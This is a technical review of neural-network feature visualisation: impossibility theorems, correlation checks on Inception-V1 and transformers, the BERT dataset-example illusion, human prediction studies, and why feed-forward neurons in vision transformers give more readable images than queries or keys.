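This decoder does not use the pictures and always outputs the value halfway between the minimum and maximum activation. If activations run from 0 to 1, it always outputs 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5.

Theorem 1 is that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ in a given class, the same class contains a function $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

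$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f'))\rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The theorem holds for the class of all functions, for those that a neural network can compute, and even for monotonic functions, which never change direction. Two functions of a single number between 0 and 1 show why:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x).$$

Both functions rise from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, so they share the same four items. But at $x=0.5$ the first is 0 and the second is 1. A decoder given only those items must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.5 for each function, and any other estimate is further off for one of them.

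These functions are ordinary, since $f_1$ is a single ReLU unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of −1. The argument doesn't depend on the ties created by their flat stretches, such as $f_1$ being at its minimum everywhere up to 0.5. If the flat parts are tilted slightly, the functions reach their extremes only at 0 and 1 but still take values of 0.01 and 0.99 in the middle.

A researcher might settle for less and ask only whether a new input puts the unit nearer its maximum or its minimum. Let $m$ be the midpoint $(f_{\min}+f_{\max})/2$, and let $\mathbf{1}_{f>m}$ equal 1 wherever the activation exceeds $m$ and 0 elsewhere. By Theorem 2, for every decoder and every $f$ that is not constant, there is again an $f'$ in the class with the same extremes and

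$$\big\lVert \mathbf{1}_{f'>m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f'))>m} \big\rVert_\infty \ge 1,$$

which means that the decoder puts at least one input on the wrong side of the midpoint. In the example, that input is 0.5. It belongs to the upper half for $f_2$ and the lower half for $f_1$, so either answer is wrong for one of them.

### What the researcher would have to know already

Geirhos and colleagues then made increasingly strong assumptions about the unit to find out when its extremes become informative.

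| What the researcher knows about the unit | Can they predict $f(x)$, exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| Training has minimised the network's average loss | No | No |
| Its activation changes at no more than a known rate $L$ | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or sloping linear pieces) | No | No |
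| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in the table means that predictions are not guaranteed, though they may still be right for a particular unit. Assuming that the function is convex lowers the error that Geirhos and colleagues prove unavoidable from half the range to a quarter. Knowing the function's maximum rate of change, $L$, does not lower this error if $L$ is at least twice the average slope between the weakest and the strongest input. In image networks, imperceptible changes to the pixels can change activations sharply, so a realistic $L$ is probably too large to help.

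A unit's strongest and weakest inputs don't determine its response to other inputs, even when the unit is just a weighted sum. Take two units with two pixels each, $0.1a + 0.9b$ and $0.9a + 0.1b$, where both pixels lie between 0 and 1. Both units have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), yet at (1, 0) the first gives 0.1 and the second 0.9. The extremes don't reveal the weights here because each pixel is limited separately. If the limit applied to the length of the image instead, as it did for the two-pixel unit with weights 3 and 4, the strongest image would have its pixels in the same ratio as the weights, so it would differ between the two units. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that regularisation could make an affine function predictable from its visualisation. But a deep network is not affine, and the direction of its strongest input does not determine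 its response to other inputs.

### Following visualisations through Inception-V1

The theorems show that a visualisation can mislead, but not that it does so in a network that someone has trained in the usual way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore devised a check. If a visualisation of the class "cat" explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units as those photographs on its way through the network. They used output classes because training gives each of these units a known meaning. The check on Inception-V1 went as follows:

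1. They drew ten ImageNet classes at random and generated ten visualisations of each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. They ran the visualisations and ImageNet's validation photographs through the network, left out photographs that it misclassified, and recorded the activations at 138 layers and sublayers.
3. At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations caused by two images. It is 1 if both images put the layer's values in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
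4. They averaged the correlations separately for pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs made of a visualisation and a photograph of its class ($r_{\text{vis}}$).

They worked with a sample of the pairs, since comparing all of them would have taken about 1,800 years. The final score places the visualisations on a scale between the two kinds of photograph pairs:

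$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Suppose that at some layer photographs of the same class correlate at 0.30, photographs of different classes at 0.20, and visualisations with photographs of their own class at 0.21. The score is then 0.1, so a visualisation of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat barely more than a photograph of a pizza does.

The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. A low score in the earliest layers would be harmless on its own, because an image can show a cat without a photograph's fine texture. But the low scores continued into the middle layers, where a good visualisation should activate the same detectors of shapes and parts as a photograph does.

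Visualisations look unlike anything in the training data, but unfamiliar content alone doesn't account for their low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a set of photographs containing none of ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO class resembled one another far more than the visualisations resembled photographs of their class. However, a visualisation may be much further from ImageNet than any NINCO photograph.

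The score depends on where features appear in an image, because it correlates activations position by position. The largest layer, for example, holds 802,816 values, which is 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions. A visualisation with several small cat faces could score poorly even if it activates the right channels, because it activates them in the wrong places. The score also divides by a very small number in layers where $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ are nearly equal. Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

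A high score would not prove much either. In the paper's own example, all cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass the check but still suggest the wrong feature.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that does pass. It starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximises

$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\rVert,$$

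where $\tau$ is a random transformation and $f_\ell$ stands for the activations of an early layer. The penalty keeps those activations close to the photograph's. In a test with 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, again on Inception-V1, conventional visualisations correlated weakly with photographs of their class at most layers. The altered photographs, by contrast, correlated with other photographs of the class even more strongly, on average, than those correlated with one another.

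The comparison excluded the photograph from which each altered image was made. Even so, images that start as photographs and must stay close to them in an early layer have a large advantage in this check. *Feature Accentuation* also gives an example of how such an image can mislead. Maximising the class "school bus" on a photograph of an iguana adds features of a bus, although the network had detected nothing bus-like in the iguana.

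### How the check would work on a transformer

The same procedure would suit a vision transformer with some changes. A researcher could start with the class images that Zhu and Cangelosi made for ViT-B/16, run them and correctly classified photographs through the model, record the residual stream after each of the 12 blocks, and calculate the score at each depth. Recording the feed-forward neurons, queries, keys and values as well would show in which module the activations for the visualisations and the photographs diverge.

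Comparing the stream patch by patch would again lower the similarity score when the same object appears in a different place, so it would be sensible to compare averages over the patches here too. All images also share the same learned position vectors, which make the activations for any two images more alike. Subtracting the average activations of many photographs would remove that shared part. A rank correlation depends on the choice of axes, and the architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes. Cosine similarity stays the same when the axes rotate, so it would be safer.

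A query or a hidden neuron has no class label, so its visualisation can't be compared with photographs of the same class. It could instead be compared with the dataset examples that most strongly activate the target, with random photographs as the lower baseline. The comparison would use only the layers before the target.

Nobody appears to have published this check for a transformer. The closest evidence is the comparison by Görgün and colleagues, in which the transformer ViT-L/32 assigned few of the Fourier and MACO images to the intended class.

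An image optimised for a class unit can fail to be classified as that class, because optimisation raises the class's score without holding the others down, and another class can end up higher. When Görgün and colleagues used MACO to generate an image of a Maltese dog from ResNet50, a convolutional network, the network's top predictions for it were "silky terrier" at 41 per cent and "coral reef" at 20 per cent.

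Generated images can also be classified correctly while their features remain far from those of photographs. The supplement to *VITAL* includes plug-in inversion, an older method based on data augmentation. ViT-L/32 classified all the plug-in inversion images correctly, but their distance from photographs in the transformer's features was 293, twice that of VITAL's images. These distances cover only the end of the network, where the scores on Inception-V1 were highest, so the earlier blocks of a transformer remain untested.

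### A predicted face area in TRIBE v2

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, compared an optimised image with a photograph in a model built on a transformer. TRIBE v2 predicts how strongly a video activates about 20,000 points on the surface of the human brain, as a brain scanner would measure it. It does so from the activations of two layers of V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer with 40 layers. Bladon and Bent kept both models fixed and optimised greyscale still images for seven brain regions, with the objective

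$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R}\hat y_v \;-\; \frac{1}{|\bar R|}\sum_{v \in \bar R}\hat y_v \;-\; \lambda\lVert S\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat y_v$ is the predicted activation at point $v$, $R$ is the target region, $\bar R$ is the rest of the cortex, and $S$ contains the image's wave coefficients. Without the second term, the images tended to activate many regions at once.

One target was the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds more to faces than to other objects. Its predicted activation was −0.020 for random noise, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face, 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.339 for the optimised image, about four times the value for the photograph.

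The exact factor means little because the predictions are deviations from an average, so the ratio depends on where zero is set. Measured from the noise level, it is 3.6. Bladon and Bent also used only one photograph, so this is not a true activation ratio. A search through many photographs might well find a face with a value above 0.080. All the figures are predictions by the model, and nobody showed the images to a person in a scanner.

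If other photographs of faces give similar values, the model's responses to ordinary faces fall only in the lowest quarter of the range up to the optimised image's activation. The optimised image is a good guide to those responses only if the same features raise the activation throughout the range. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ show that we can't infer this from the top of the range alone.

Still, the images mostly agreed with what neuroscientists know about these regions. All five runs for the face area contained shapes like eyes, noses or jaws. From V1 to V4, four successive stages of visual processing, the patterns became larger and more complex. The images for MT, a region that responds to motion, had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the input was a still image. The result for a region that responds to scenes was less clear. It had parallel lines but nothing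 that looked like a place. These are Bladon and Bent's own descriptions, not blind ratings.

Activation was a poor guide to which image was most informative. The image with the highest activation for the face area was not clearly the most face-like. A colour version reached 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale image, although it had a layer of high-frequency texture over the face. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by eye from several runs. In their published grid, they replaced one image for the face area with the clearest face the method had produced. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it favours images that confirm what the researcher expects.

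The input that activates a target most strongly may not be specific to that target. The image for V3 had a predicted activation of 0.179 in V3 and 0.251 in V4. A researcher who saw only the V3 value could wrongly conclude that the image was specific to V3.

### Worst cases and trained units

The main reply to the theorems is that they concern worst cases. They guarantee that, for any visualisation, some function fits it and still makes the decoder fail, but they don't show how often training produces such a function. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open, because answering it would require a much better theory of what networks learn from real data. They add that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to produce easily. That is a fair point against calling the examples contrived, but functions that are easy to learn may still be rare in trained networks.

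The theorems also measure error at the worst possible input, and nearly all of the input space is noise that no camera would record. A researcher who only wants to predict responses to photographs may see a much smaller error on average. The average gap between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is still 0.5, so large errors aren't always limited to a few odd inputs, but no theorem shows that this holds for photographs.

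If simple functions are easier to read from a visualisation, units with a nearly linear response should be easier to understand. There is a little evidence for this in trained units, which Geirhos and colleagues call preliminary. For each of 84 units in Inception-V1, they began gradient ascent at the 20 photographs that activate the unit most and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. People in an earlier experiment had tended to predict a unit's activations better when its gradient turned less at the start, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's performance. But the relationship weakened when all 512 steps were included, and a second measure, the path's distance from a straight line, showed no relationship.

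Visualisations also remain useful for exploration despite these objections. An image can suggest that a unit detects fur, and the researcher can then test this by comparing the unit's activations on photographs with and without fur. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. They also showed that someone who controls a network can alter its visualisations almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on natural images, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualisations.

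### The strongest sentences in four corpora

Dataset examples pass the check on Inception-V1 by definition, since they are natural images and the network processes them as such. But they too show only the extremes of a unit's response, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly nearby. The examples also depend on the corpus, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found when they changed corpora in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021).

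Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, an early transformer language model. BERT adds a special token to every sentence, and that token's final vector of 768 numbers is often used as a summary of the sentence. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. For each coordinate they examined, they read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

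The top sentences for coordinate 221 among questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. Those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list on its own suggests a clear interpretation, but all three interpretations differ.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or contained the strongest examples. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of strongest examples for single coordinates, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. They also both found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of strongest examples for random directions in the same space, so a consistent set of top examples is no evidence that a coordinate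 has a meaning of its own. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Sentences from different sources occupy different regions, which a linear classifier can separate with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Annotators also contribute, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

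A few unusual sentences can also appear at the top of many lists. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. One question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. Removing the most distant sentences did not eliminate the illusion, so these outliers are only part of the cause.

The study shows that natural inputs can mislead in much the same way as optimised ones, and that checking a second corpus is an easy way to test for this. It covers one model and mainly its last layer, with an informal look at layers 2 and 7. It doesn't show that dataset examples for feed-forward neurons or for image models are equally unstable.

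Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked beyond the top examples by sorting the sentences of each source into five equal groups by a coordinate's value and counting how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. By chance, a token's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five groups in 1.7 per cent of cases. Within a single source, it did so for 23 to 30 per cent of coordinate-token pairs. For 1.9 per cent of pairs, it did so in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance if the sources were independent. Some coordinates therefore have a stable relationship with particular words. Among the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as coordinate 275 increased, a trend that could not be seen in a list of the ten strongest questions.

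## Whether visualisations help people predict a unit

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues do not show how well people can predict a real unit's behaviour from its visualisation. Researchers have measured this with two tasks. In one, participants choose which of two photographs activates a unit more. In the other, they see two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and predict which covering changes the activation more. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy in both.

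### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used channels of Inception v1, averaging each channel's activation over all positions. Participants saw two test photographs, one from those that activate the channel most and one from those that activate it least. Beside them were nine reference images for high activation and nine for low activation. The reference images were either optimised images, made with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, or other photographs from ImageNet.

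The ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without any references they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72 against 91 per cent. Showing a single strongly activating image lowered both scores, to 64 per cent for an optimised image and 73 per cent for a photograph. Photographs helped more at most layers. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't, and channels picked for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier than random ones.

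Photographs may have an unfair advantage over visualisations when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this kind of test because people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but a participant can match one dog photograph to another without knowing which part of the dog matters, so a high score doesn't always mean the participant understands the unit.

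Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task online with nine models and more than 1,900 participants. They sampled about 84 units from each model and collected 30 valid answers per unit. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on every model. Optimised images helped less than photographs on all seven convolutional networks. One of these networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and its optimised images helped more than those of the ordinary version.

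Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the diversity term for each unit so that the optimised images activated it at least as strongly as the best photographs did. People still learned less from the optimised images than from photographs, so weak activation does not explain the difference.

The other two models were vision transformers, ViT-B and a CLIP version of it. For these, the researchers tested only photographs, and only units from the feed-forward layers. ViT-B scored slightly below GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the comparison, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. In the CLIP transformer, units in later layers were clearly easier to predict. This correlation with depth was much weaker in ViT-B, which was trained on ImageNet alone.

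Zimmermann and colleagues left out optimised images for the transformers because the usual method gave incoherent results. Ghiasi and colleagues' method gave intelligible images, but only with a step that adds large-scale noise, which Zimmermann and colleagues considered a random search for activating images. Even if the images were found that way, they might still have helped people predict a unit's response, so a test would have been informative.

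They also made the task harder for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations and counterparts from the low end. Performance fell almost to chance with optimised references. It also dropped sharply with photographs as references, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ illustrated this weakness, which affects dataset examples as well as optimised images.

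Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations has a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak at high activations. This makes it less likely that moderately activating photographs contain a different feature from the strongest ones. If they did, no reference image could have helped. Several features could still overlap within one hump, though.

### Covering part of a photograph

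If optimised images isolate the causes of an activation, as Olah and colleagues argued, they should help people predict how the activation changes when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in their 2021 paper *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They again used Inception v1, with channels from nine layers and two of the branches within them.

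The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed the square to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and to keep it as high as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for instance, they should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw different reference images, and two of the researchers also did the task as experts.

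| Reference images | Online participants, % correct | Experts, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67 | 69 |
| Nine photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

All the reference images helped a little, and optimised images had no significant advantage over the others. The abstract gives 68 per cent accuracy for optimised images, but this figure does not change the comparison. Simple rules that use no information about the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63 per cent accuracy, as does always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area.

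These results are evidence against a large causal advantage, but the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a small one. A square of fixed size often covers several features at once, or only part of the important one. Participants performed at or just above chance on most units, and they tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. Smaller or better-shaped coverings might have revealed a difference between the methods.

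Fel and colleagues used a similar task to test MACO, their method with fixed wave magnitudes, on two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet50) and a ViT. The targets were 19 output classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot. In a pilot that kept the squares in their original places, participants who saw no visualisations were right in 83 per cent of trials, because one square often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

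The analysis covered the answers of 174 people. Compared with seeing no visualisations, seeing MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the transparency mask and 2.5 without it. Someone who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time would be right about 75 per cent of the time with the mask and 79 per cent without it. Images made with the older Fourier method gave no significant improvement over seeing none.

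Participants found the ViT the hardest network to predict. Their odds of answering correctly were 1.6 times higher for ResNet50 and 1.4 times higher for VGG16. But this comparison includes participants who saw no visualisations, so some of the difficulty may come from the covered photographs. The statistical analysis treats each method's benefit as the same for all three networks, because letting it vary did not improve the fit. It therefore gives no separate estimate of how much MACO helps with the ViT.

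Görgün and colleagues followed the same protocol with 42 participants to test VITAL, which matches the features of reference photographs. They used four output classes and nine inner neurons of ResNet50. For the inner neurons, people were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the Fourier method. There were 126 answers per method, so VITAL led MACO by eight answers. For the classes, people were right 100 per cent of the time with VITAL and 93 per cent with MACO, a difference of three answers out of 42. The published results include no group without visualisations. Given the 83 per cent in the MACO pilot, people might have answered many of these questions correctly without them.

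### Ratings, descriptions and expert labels

In a larger study, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers for judgements instead of predictions. The volunteers first rated, from 1 to 5, how well class images fitted the class name. They then rated how well images for inner neurons resembled the photographs that activate those neurons most. Finally, they described class images in their own words, and the researchers used a language model to measure how close each description was to the hidden class name.

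VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in both rating tasks. Its median similarity score for the free descriptions was more than 0.2 higher. Ratings of resemblance to strongly activating photographs favour VITAL because it uses such photographs as its references. The free descriptions are better evidence because participants had no label or photograph to match. The class comparisons also included DeepInversion, which does not work on transformers, so the class images must have come from a convolutional network.

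In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on top of UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. For each class, they optimised images to maximise that class's logit. Four pathologists then assigned a class to both real and optimised images, or marked them as uncertain.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several people. It is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Among pathologists, kappa for nine types of colorectal tissue was 0.75 on real images and 0.31 on optimised ones. Fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour tissue remained fairly recognisable in the optimised images, but the pathologists often disagreed over connective tissue and smooth muscle. Agreement on optimised images was lower still for eleven types of cancer.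 The pathologists also agreed less on real images of these cancers, so the visualisations only partly explain the lower agreement.

Gustav and colleagues also grouped real images by their class-token vectors after an intermediate layer (14 of 24), averaged the vectors in each group, and optimised an image to reproduce each average. For these images, kappa was 0.58 on the tissue types. On cancers, it ranged from 0.82 for four broad groups to 0.11 for eleven separate types. The images were optimised to reproduce a whole vector rather than maximise a single coordinate, so their readability is weak evidence of what any one coordinate detects.

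Agreement among experts also does not show that they can predict a unit's activations. Four pathologists could all recognise fat in an image and still be wrong about which real images activate the unit. The study measured whether they recognised familiar tissue and did not test whether they could predict activations.

### Rare triggers, new hypotheses and missing data

The prediction tasks use test photographs from a standard collection, so they can't measure whether a visualisation reveals a trigger that the collection lacks. In the earlier two-pixel example, the optimised image reveals the role of $b$. But participants would predict less accurately with it than with the best natural image, because they would look for $b$, which neither test photograph contains.

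The tasks also give participants two answers to choose from, whereas a researcher studying an unknown unit first has to come up with an explanation. For a unit that responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most strongly would probably show whole birds, as Zimmermann and colleagues note, but an optimised image might show only the feathers. The free descriptions in the VITAL study come closest to testing whether people can work out an explanation themselves, but the correct answers were known class names. For a hidden neuron, participants would have to write down what they think it detects, and researchers would then test each description on new images.

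Finally, dataset examples depend on the corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. The CLIP models in the nine-model study were trained on 400 million images paired with text, but all the photographs in the experiment came from ImageNet. If a unit responds mainly to something rare in ImageNet, even the ImageNet photographs that activate it most may be misleading. Optimisation is more useful in such cases, or when a model's training images are private. This advantage is smaller for VITAL, because it also needs suitable reference photographs.

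### Which parts of a transformer people have tested

None of the studies covered here compares human performance across the modules of a transformer. The evidence on feed-forward layers comes only from photographs, and the MACO study tested optimised images only for output classes. The pathology study adds expert labels for output classes and for the class token's vector at one layer. No participant had to predict a query, key or value.

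Scores from different studies can't fill this gap, because the tasks and the difficulty of the test images differ. A direct comparison would test how well people predict units from each module in one transformer block when given optimised images, photographs or no references. If photographs helped people predict a coordinate of a key but optimised images did not, the optimisation recipe would be the likely problem. If neither helped, the coordinate might have no meaning that people can recognise.

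## Which parts of a vision transformer give readable images

In the most direct comparison of a transformer's modules, Ghiasi and colleagues found that only feed-forward neurons gave readable images. They attribute this to the number of feed-forward neurons, which in ViT-B/16, their main model, is four times the number of coordinates in the queries, keys or values. But the feed-forward neurons also come straight after a nonlinearity, which could also explain the result. Other researchers report recognisable patterns for block outputs (the residual stream after a block), which have neither advantage.

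### The recipe and its results

Let $A_{l,p}(x)$ be the list of numbers that a module in layer $l$ computes for patch $p$ of the image $x$. The target is entry $i$ of that list, summed over all patches. The full objective subtracts a total variation penalty and adds up the results for eight randomly altered copies of the image, $a_1(x)$ to $a_8(x)$:

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \sum_{k=1}^{8}\Big[\sum_p \big(A_{l,p}(a_k(x))\big)_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(a_k(x))\Big].$$

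The software makes each copy in three steps:

1. It shifts the image by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically.
2. It multiplies the colours by a random factor between 0.37 and 2.7 and adds a random offset between −1 and 1 to each channel.
3. It adds random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation that falls steadily from 0.5 at the start of the run to zero at the end.

Ghiasi and colleagues call the third step "Gaussian smoothing", although it adds noise rather than blurring the image. The Adam optimiser takes 400 steps, using new copies at each step, while the learning rate falls from 0.1 to zero. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.00005. Generating an image takes at most 90 seconds on one graphics card.

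High-frequency patterns dominated the images for queries, keys and values, and the images from early layers looked like those from deep layers. The images for feed-forward neurons, measured after the GELU, had recognisable content. One neuron in the sixth layer seems to respond to grass together with snow. In the photograph that activates it most, it is active on the background but not on the wolf in front. A neuron in the last layer responds to shopping carts.

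The images for the 38 models, from families such as DeiT, Swin and Twins, show feed-forward neurons, so they support only the claim that these neurons give readable images. The published failures to get readable images from queries, keys and values come from the original ViT.

Ghiasi and colleagues judged the images by eye, but they paired many of them with dataset examples and activation maps, which sometimes corrected the first impression. For one neuron in a CLIP model, the optimised image shows a crowd of people, but the photographs that activate the neuron most contain many copies of other objects. The neuron seems to respond to repetition, whatever the object, so even a readable image can suggest too narrow a label.

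They report no blind ratings and no activation ratios. The ratios would help to explain the noisy images. If a noisy image activates a key coordinate far more than any photograph does, the optimiser has found an adversarial pattern, but if it activates the coordinate less, the optimiser has failed to find a good input. The high-frequency patterns suggest the adversarial explanation, but confirming it would require the ratios.

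*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) sets a stricter standard for readability by testing whether people can predict where a feature will be active in a new image and whether they can describe it accurately. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 participants on sparse autoencoder latents from six vision transformers. The two tests ranked the models similarly. Researchers could give the same tests to people who have seen optimised images of keys or feed-forward neurons.

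### Width or nonlinearity

Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesise that a vision transformer packs so much information into 768 coordinates that each one responds to many unrelated things, while the 3,072 feed-forward neurons give the network room to store features more separately. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) later repeat the idea as a general belief that feed-forward layers have less superposition because they expand the number of dimensions.

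The comparison cannot separate this explanation from one based on the nonlinearity, because the two properties occur together in ViT-B/16:

| Target | Numbers per patch | Nonlinearity applied to each number | Images reported by Ghiasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys or values | 768 (12 heads of 64) | None | High-frequency patterns in early and deep layers |
| Input to the attention module | 768 | None | Roughly meaningful in early layers, not in deep ones |
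| Feed-forward neurons | 3,072 | GELU | Readable |

GELU acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning features with single neurons. Attention doesn't favour individual query dimensions in this way, since rotating all of a head's queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged.

Even if room for features is what matters, a wider layer also needs a nonlinearity to provide it. A matrix can turn 768 numbers into 3,072, but the results still fill only a 768-dimensional part of the larger space. The nonlinearity, GELU, bends that part into further dimensions.

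The smallest DeiT model is a partial test of the width explanation. Its residual stream has only 192 dimensions, so its feed-forward module has 768 neurons, the same as the number of query coordinates in ViT-B/16. Ghiasi and colleagues include its images in their survey of feed-forward features. If those images are as readable as the rest, having only 768 coordinates is not enough to make images unreadable. But the module is still four times as wide as the stream, and a small model may have fewer features to store.

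Broader evidence also favours width. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the task of choosing which of two photographs activates a unit more. An image-similarity model compares the test photographs with reference photographs, and the score is the average probability of a correct choice. The score correlated at 0.80 with human performance on individual units.

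They calculated the score for more than 70 million units in 835 models. Among convolutional and linear layers, those that were wide relative to the rest of their model scored higher, with a correlation of 0.94 across five width groups. For batch normalisation layers, the correlation was only 0.41. They caution that other factors, such as depth, may vary with width. The reference images were photographs, so the result concerns how readable the units are, not how well optimisation works on them. It also provides little evidence about feed-forward neurons in transformers, because the paper describes its vision transformer units as coming from the linear layers in attention heads.

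Width and nonlinearity may not fully explain why feed-forward neurons give more readable images than keys, because the optimisation settings may also suit feed-forward neurons better. In a study of nine models, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best settings depended heavily on the model and the unit's location, and sometimes differed between two units in the same layer. The readable feed-forward images depend on the added noise, so a different setting might improve the images for keys.

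Summing over patches also affects the modules differently. Suppose a coordinate is 3 at one patch and −3 at another. For a query coordinate, the sum is 0. For a feed-forward neuron with these values before the GELU, the sum after it is about 2.99, because GELU maps −3 to nearly 0. The optimiser can therefore get a high sum for a neuron by activating it strongly in one part of the image, but for a query coordinate it must also avoid negative values elsewhere.

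### An experiment to separate them

A researcher could separate the effects of width and nonlinearity by comparing two vision transformers that differ only in their feed-forward modules. One would have the usual 3,072 neurons per block and the other 768, both with GELU and a residual stream of 768 numbers. The researcher would visualise single neurons and random directions in the space of neuron activations in each model. A random direction combines the activations of many of these neurons, so it does not line up with the axes on which GELU acts.

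| Target | Width of the space | Lines up with the GELU axes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron in the wide model | 3,072 | Yes |
| Random direction in the wide model | 3,072 | No |
| Neuron in the narrow model | 768 | Yes |
| Random direction in the narrow model | 768 | No |

If only width matters, neurons and random directions in the wide model should both give more readable images than either does in the narrow model. If the GELU axes matter, neurons should give more readable images than random directions in both models. If both factors contribute, neurons in the wide model should give the most readable images and random directions in the narrow model the least.

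For a fair comparison, the researcher should rescale the projections on random directions and pass them through a GELU before summing over patches. These projections can be negative, so the cancellation described above would otherwise put random directions at a disadvantage. The researcher should also give each kind of target the same amount of tuning and report activation ratios. The narrow model would probably classify less accurately, so it would help to compare the two models at similar accuracy, for example by stopping the wide model's training early.

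To test an image, people who don't know which target produced it could use it to predict how that target responds to new photographs. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's automated score could extend this test to thousands of targets, since it works for any direction in activation space. They have tried it with both optimised images and photographs, though it may need different settings for each.

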